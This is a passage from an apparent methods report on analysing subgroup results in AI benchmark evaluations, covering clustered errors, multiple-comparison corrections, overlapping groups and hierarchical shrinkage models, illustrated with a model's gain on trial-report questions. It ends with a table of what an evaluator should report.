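Neither corrected result shows that the model failed to improve at reading trial reports. A gain of 20 points is well within the self-contained interval. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 12 points, the developer would need about 55 trial reports instead of 20. The evidence is better for the suite as a whole, on which the model gained 5.7 points with a standard error of 2.2 (p = 0.01). The developer can therefore say that the new version reads better in general, but not that it improved especially on trial reports.

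### Allowing for only 20 clusters

Even p = 0.09 is slightly too low, because it relies on a normal approximation and a standard error estimated from only 20 documents. The usual small-sample correction divides the squared deviations by 19 instead of 20, which raises the standard error to 0.072. A t-distribution with 19 degrees of freedom then gives p = 0.11 and an interval from −3 to 27 points.

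The developer can avoid both approximations by swapping the "old" and "new" labels on whole documents at a time. Eleven documents have a nonzero net change, so there are 2¹¹ = 2,048 arrangements. In 300 of them, the total change is at least 12 questions in either direction, so p is 0.15. The test assumes that, if retraining had no effect, gains and losses on a document would be equally likely.

Resampling is a third option, but the result depends on what the developer resamples. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) compares two methods for data with several texts per person. The *cluster bootstrap* draws people at random with replacement and keeps all their texts. The *hierarchical bootstrap* also redraws the texts within each person, which makes it more conservative. For the trial reports, the standard error is about 7.0 points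 with the cluster bootstrap and about 8.0 with the hierarchical bootstrap. The document totals already include the variation between questions on the same document, so redrawing the questions counts some of that variation twice.

*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) proposes a hierarchical bootstrap for agents that operate computer programs. It calculates a success rate for each app, then resamples scenarios, settings and attempts within that app. The apps stay fixed, so the interval doesn't cover performance on new apps.

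### Testing all ten groups

The developer will probably want results for the other nine document types too. If none of the ten had truly changed and the tests were independent, ten tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of giving at least one false positive.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method, the standard way to control the false discovery rate, compares each p-value with a limit that depends on its rank. With ten tests and a rate of 5%, the limit is 0.005 for the smallest p-value, 0.010 for the next, and so on up to 0.050 for the largest. The analyst finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, then reports that group and every group ranked above it. The p-values in the table come from self-contained tests that use the normal approximation and a standard error of 7.1 points for every group.

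| Document type | Change (points) | p | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manuals | +24 | 0.0007 | 0.005 |
| Contracts | +19 | 0.007 | 0.010 |
| News articles | +16 | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| Tax forms | −16 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Trial reports | +12 | 0.09 | 0.025 |
| Recipes | +5 | 0.48 | 0.030 |
| Lectures | −5 | 0.48 | 0.035 |
| Letters | +4 | 0.57 | 0.040 |
| Essays | −2 | 0.78 | 0.045 |
| Minutes of meetings | 0 | 1.00 | 0.050 |

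Four types would count as changed without any correction, but the method reports only two, manuals and contracts. Raising the false discovery rate to 10% doubles all the limits, and the method then reports four again, including the decline on tax forms.

Only manuals would pass a Bonferroni cutoff of 0.005 or Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its cutoff. *GraSP* (2026), a paper on AI agents' skills, applied Holm's method to six comparisons, two of which were close to the cutoff. Holm's method never rejects fewer hypotheses than Bonferroni, and both limit the chance of even one false positive. This standard makes sense when a developer plans to announce each result as a finding. For choosing groups to test further, a false discovery rate of 10% or more is easier to defend, as with GSEA.

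Having few clusters matters more here than it did for one group, because small p-values depend on the tails of the distribution, where the normal approximation is worst. With a t distribution with 19 degrees of freedom instead, the p-value for contracts rises from 0.007 to 0.015, and only manuals remain significant at a false discovery rate of 5%.

The method's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive dependence. Competitive tests don't meet either condition exactly, because a gain in one group counts against all the others. A more cautious version allows any kind of dependence by dividing every limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or 2.93.

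Testing only the largest score does not replace this correction. The preliminary version of GSEA compared the highest score among all the sets with the highest scores in shuffled data. Maleki and colleagues point out that a significant result from this test shows only that at least one set is associated with the condition.

### Groups that share items

The ten document types can't overlap, but skill labels usually do, as do gene sets. If two groups of 100 independent questions have 40 in common, the shared questions alone give the groups' mean changes a correlation of 0.40. *Avoiding the pitfalls of gene set enrichment analysis with SetRank* points out that overlap makes it hard to decide which of several related sets matters.

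One remedy is to give shared members less weight. *Down-weighting overlapping genes improves gene set analysis* (Tarca, Draghici and colleagues, 2012) introduced PADOG, which averages the absolute t-scores of the genes in a set and gives more weight to genes that appear in few sets. According to the SetRank paper, this improved results but may be open to biological objections. Weighting benchmark items this way would change what a group's score means. An item that requires three skills would get little weight in all three groups, although it may resemble real work more closely than an item that requires one.

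Another remedy is to remove the overlap and test again. *Detection of Pathways Affected by Positive Selection in Primate Lineages*, a study of natural selection on many genes at once, did this by pruning. The researchers removed the genes in the most significant set from all the other sets, retested those sets, and repeated the process until no sets remained. Sets that survive pruning tend to have low p-values, so the researchers estimated the false discovery rate empirically instead of using a standard formula.

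Suppose the developer also groups documents by whether they contain tables, and the group with tables shows the strongest gain in the suite. If that group includes the three trial reports that improved most, pruning removes them from the trial-report group, leaving 17 reports with a net gain of 2 on 85 questions, or 2.4 points. The apparent gain on trial reports may have been a gain in reading tables. But pruning keeps shared items only in the group that ranks first, and a group can rank first by luck. The developer could better distinguish a gain on trial reports from a gain in reading tables by writing new questions on trial reports without tables and on other documents with them.

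### Finding the items behind a result

Geneticists often look at the leading-edge subset, the genes that bring a set's GSEA score to its peak. *Distinct Transcriptional Responses to 17β-Estradiol in Human Meniscal Fibrochondrocytes*, a study of how knee-cartilage cells respond to oestrogen, counted how many significant sets had each gene in their leading-edge subset. Its researchers treated the genes with the highest counts as candidates for experiments, but cautioned that being in the subset doesn't show that a gene drives the process.

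The leading edge would be nearly useless for single answers scored 0 or 1. All the questions that gained have the same change, so they would tie at the top of the list, and the leading edge for trial reports would be the 19 questions that gained. Looking at clusters is more informative, because it shows that three trial reports account for 10 of the group's net gain of 12. Without the report that gained most, the mean change falls from 12 points to 8.4.

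Removing the best cluster always lowers the mean, so a drop alone doesn't indicate a problem. To account for this, the primate study removed the highest-scoring gene from each set and compared the result with random sets that had also lost their highest-scoring gene. The study was meant to find effects spread over many genes, so it dropped any set that was no longer significant. The developer could do the same with documents.

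The developer should then read the questions that changed. The three trial reports may all contain tables, or the new version may have stopped adding units that made the grader reject correct answers. Testing either explanation requires new questions.

### Estimating all the groups together

A *hierarchical model* estimates every group's change at once instead of testing the groups separately. It assumes that the true changes come from a common distribution, and it moves each group's estimate towards the suite average. Statisticians call this *shrinkage* or *partial pooling*. If the true changes have a standard deviation of τ and a group's standard error is s, then in the simplest version

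estimate = suite average + w × (group's change − suite average), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

The ten changes in the table have a variance of 0.0149. Sampling error accounts for 0.0050 of that, so τ² is about 0.0099 and w is about 0.66. The estimate for trial reports moves from 12 points to about 10, and that for manuals from 24 to 18. If a document type had 4 documents instead of 20, w would be 0.28 and its estimate would move most of the way to the average.

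The UK AI Security Institute has promoted these models for AI evaluation. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a Bayesian framework, which combines the data with a *prior*, an explicit assumption about which values are plausible before seeing the data. The model groups questions into benchmarks and benchmarks into domains, and estimates all the levels together. The *HiBayES* software works on logs from Inspect, the institute's evaluation tool.

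In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an estimated accuracy of 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning. The hierarchical model put overall performance midway between the two domains. Neither figure suits every purpose. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) instead weights each domain by how much users are expected to rely on it.

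Luettgau and colleagues state that their method needs no correction for multiple comparisons because one model estimates everything. This makes sense because, if the ten document types varied no more than sampling error would predict, τ would be close to zero and every estimate would shrink to the suite average, so no group would stand out. But this protection depends on the model being right, and it doesn't limit false discoveries to a stated rate.

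The prior can also matter a lot in small groups. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for the spread between domains favours values around 0.1 on the log-odds scale, or about 2.5 percentage points near 50% accuracy. The two domains differed by about 1.8 on that scale, and thousands of answers easily outweighed the prior. With 20 questions in a group and the spread fixed at 0.1, a group that the model passes half the time would have a w of only 0.05, so its own results would barely affect its estimate.

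A hierarchical model also corrects only for the levels it includes. One of the reasoning benchmarks was RACE-H, which has several questions per passage, but the example treats its questions as independent. To handle the trial reports correctly, a model would need a level for documents. Luettgau and colleagues include a level for tasks in a third example, which covers 165 tasks for AI agents with ten attempts at each. The agents usually passed all ten attempts at a task or failed all ten, so the model gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a beta distribution. It predicted the data better than a model without separate rates. Two attempts at the same task have a correlation of 1/(φ + 1), where a smaller φ means that the tasks' success rates are further apart. A φ of 3 gives a correlation of 0.25, the same as in the trial reports.

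Their rule for comparing two models is harder to accept. They treat performance as different if the two 95% intervals don't overlap, and as equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. Suppose one model's interval runs from 40% to 60%, because it has answered few questions, and another's runs from 49% to 51%. Under this rule the models would count as equivalent, although the first could easily be eight points worse. The evaluator should calculate an interval for the difference and check whether it lies within a margin chosen in advance.

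Later studies have mostly supported hierarchical models. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compared them with naive intervals and two kinds of bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of how much reasoning helps were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the cluster bootstrap. Shrinkage makes estimates more stable whether or not they are correct, so this result is better evidence of stability than of accuracy. NIST tested a similar approach on 22 language models and got narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than from simple averages, but the approach requires extra assumptions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses non-Bayesian methods overall but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends is evidence in favor of Bayesian methods.

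A safety trial is the closest parallel to the diabetes study, in which many weak signals pointed the same way. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks related to making a virus. About half could use language models as well as the internet. That group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but no single difference was significant. A hierarchical model that pooled the tasks estimated that access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is compatible with no effect, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing the data. The estimate is useful mainly for its upper limit, which makes a threefold increase unlikely.

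Evaluators can also try to infer the clusters. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and let their model estimate the number of clusters. They found that treating prompts as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Correcting for dependence normally widens the interval, but on one set of attacks the estimated success rate changed from 31% (interval 22% to 40%) to 26% (interval 24% to 28%). The interval narrowed because the model estimates the average over the clusters in the benchmark and leaves out the uncertainty about which clusters a new benchmark would contain.

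Shrinkage can hide a safety failure, just as a weighted average of a subscore and the total can. It reduces the 16-point decline on tax forms to about 9 points. For a group that could block a release, the evaluator should show the group's own estimate beside the shrunken one.

### What to report

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. Miller suggests that tables include the number of questions and clusters, and that comparisons of two models include the difference between their scores, its standard error and confidence interval, and the correlation between the scores. A group result needs a few entries beyond these.

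| What to state | Entry for the trial reports |
|---|---|
| How the evaluator chose the group | By document type, before either version ran |
| Items, clusters and attempts | 100 questions on 20 documents, one attempt per version |
| Correlation within clusters | 0.25, estimated from the changes on the same 20 documents |
| Effective number of items | 50 |
| Change, with 95% interval | +12 points (−3 to 27), using 19 degrees of freedom |
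| Hypotheses tested | Self-contained, p = 0.11; competitive against the other 900 questions, p = 0.35 |
| Other groups tested | Nine, with a false discovery rate of 5% |
| Item-level data | Both versions' scores on every question, with document labels |

The count of other groups should include any the evaluator tested but left out of the table. If the correlation is assumed or comes from another suite, the evaluator should say so and also give the result for a higher correlation. At a correlation of 0.50, the VIF for the trial reports would be 3 and the effective number of items 33.

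With the item-level data, readers can check everything else in the table and regroup the questions if they doubt the labels. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* recommends publishing the original item, the exact model input, the model's settings, its response and the score. It acknowledges the objection that published questions can leak into training data. For private or dangerous prompts, an evaluator can withhold the text and release only the scores, with a code for each item, cluster and group. Readers could then recalculate every figure for the trial reports, but they couldn't judge whether the questions were labelled correctly.
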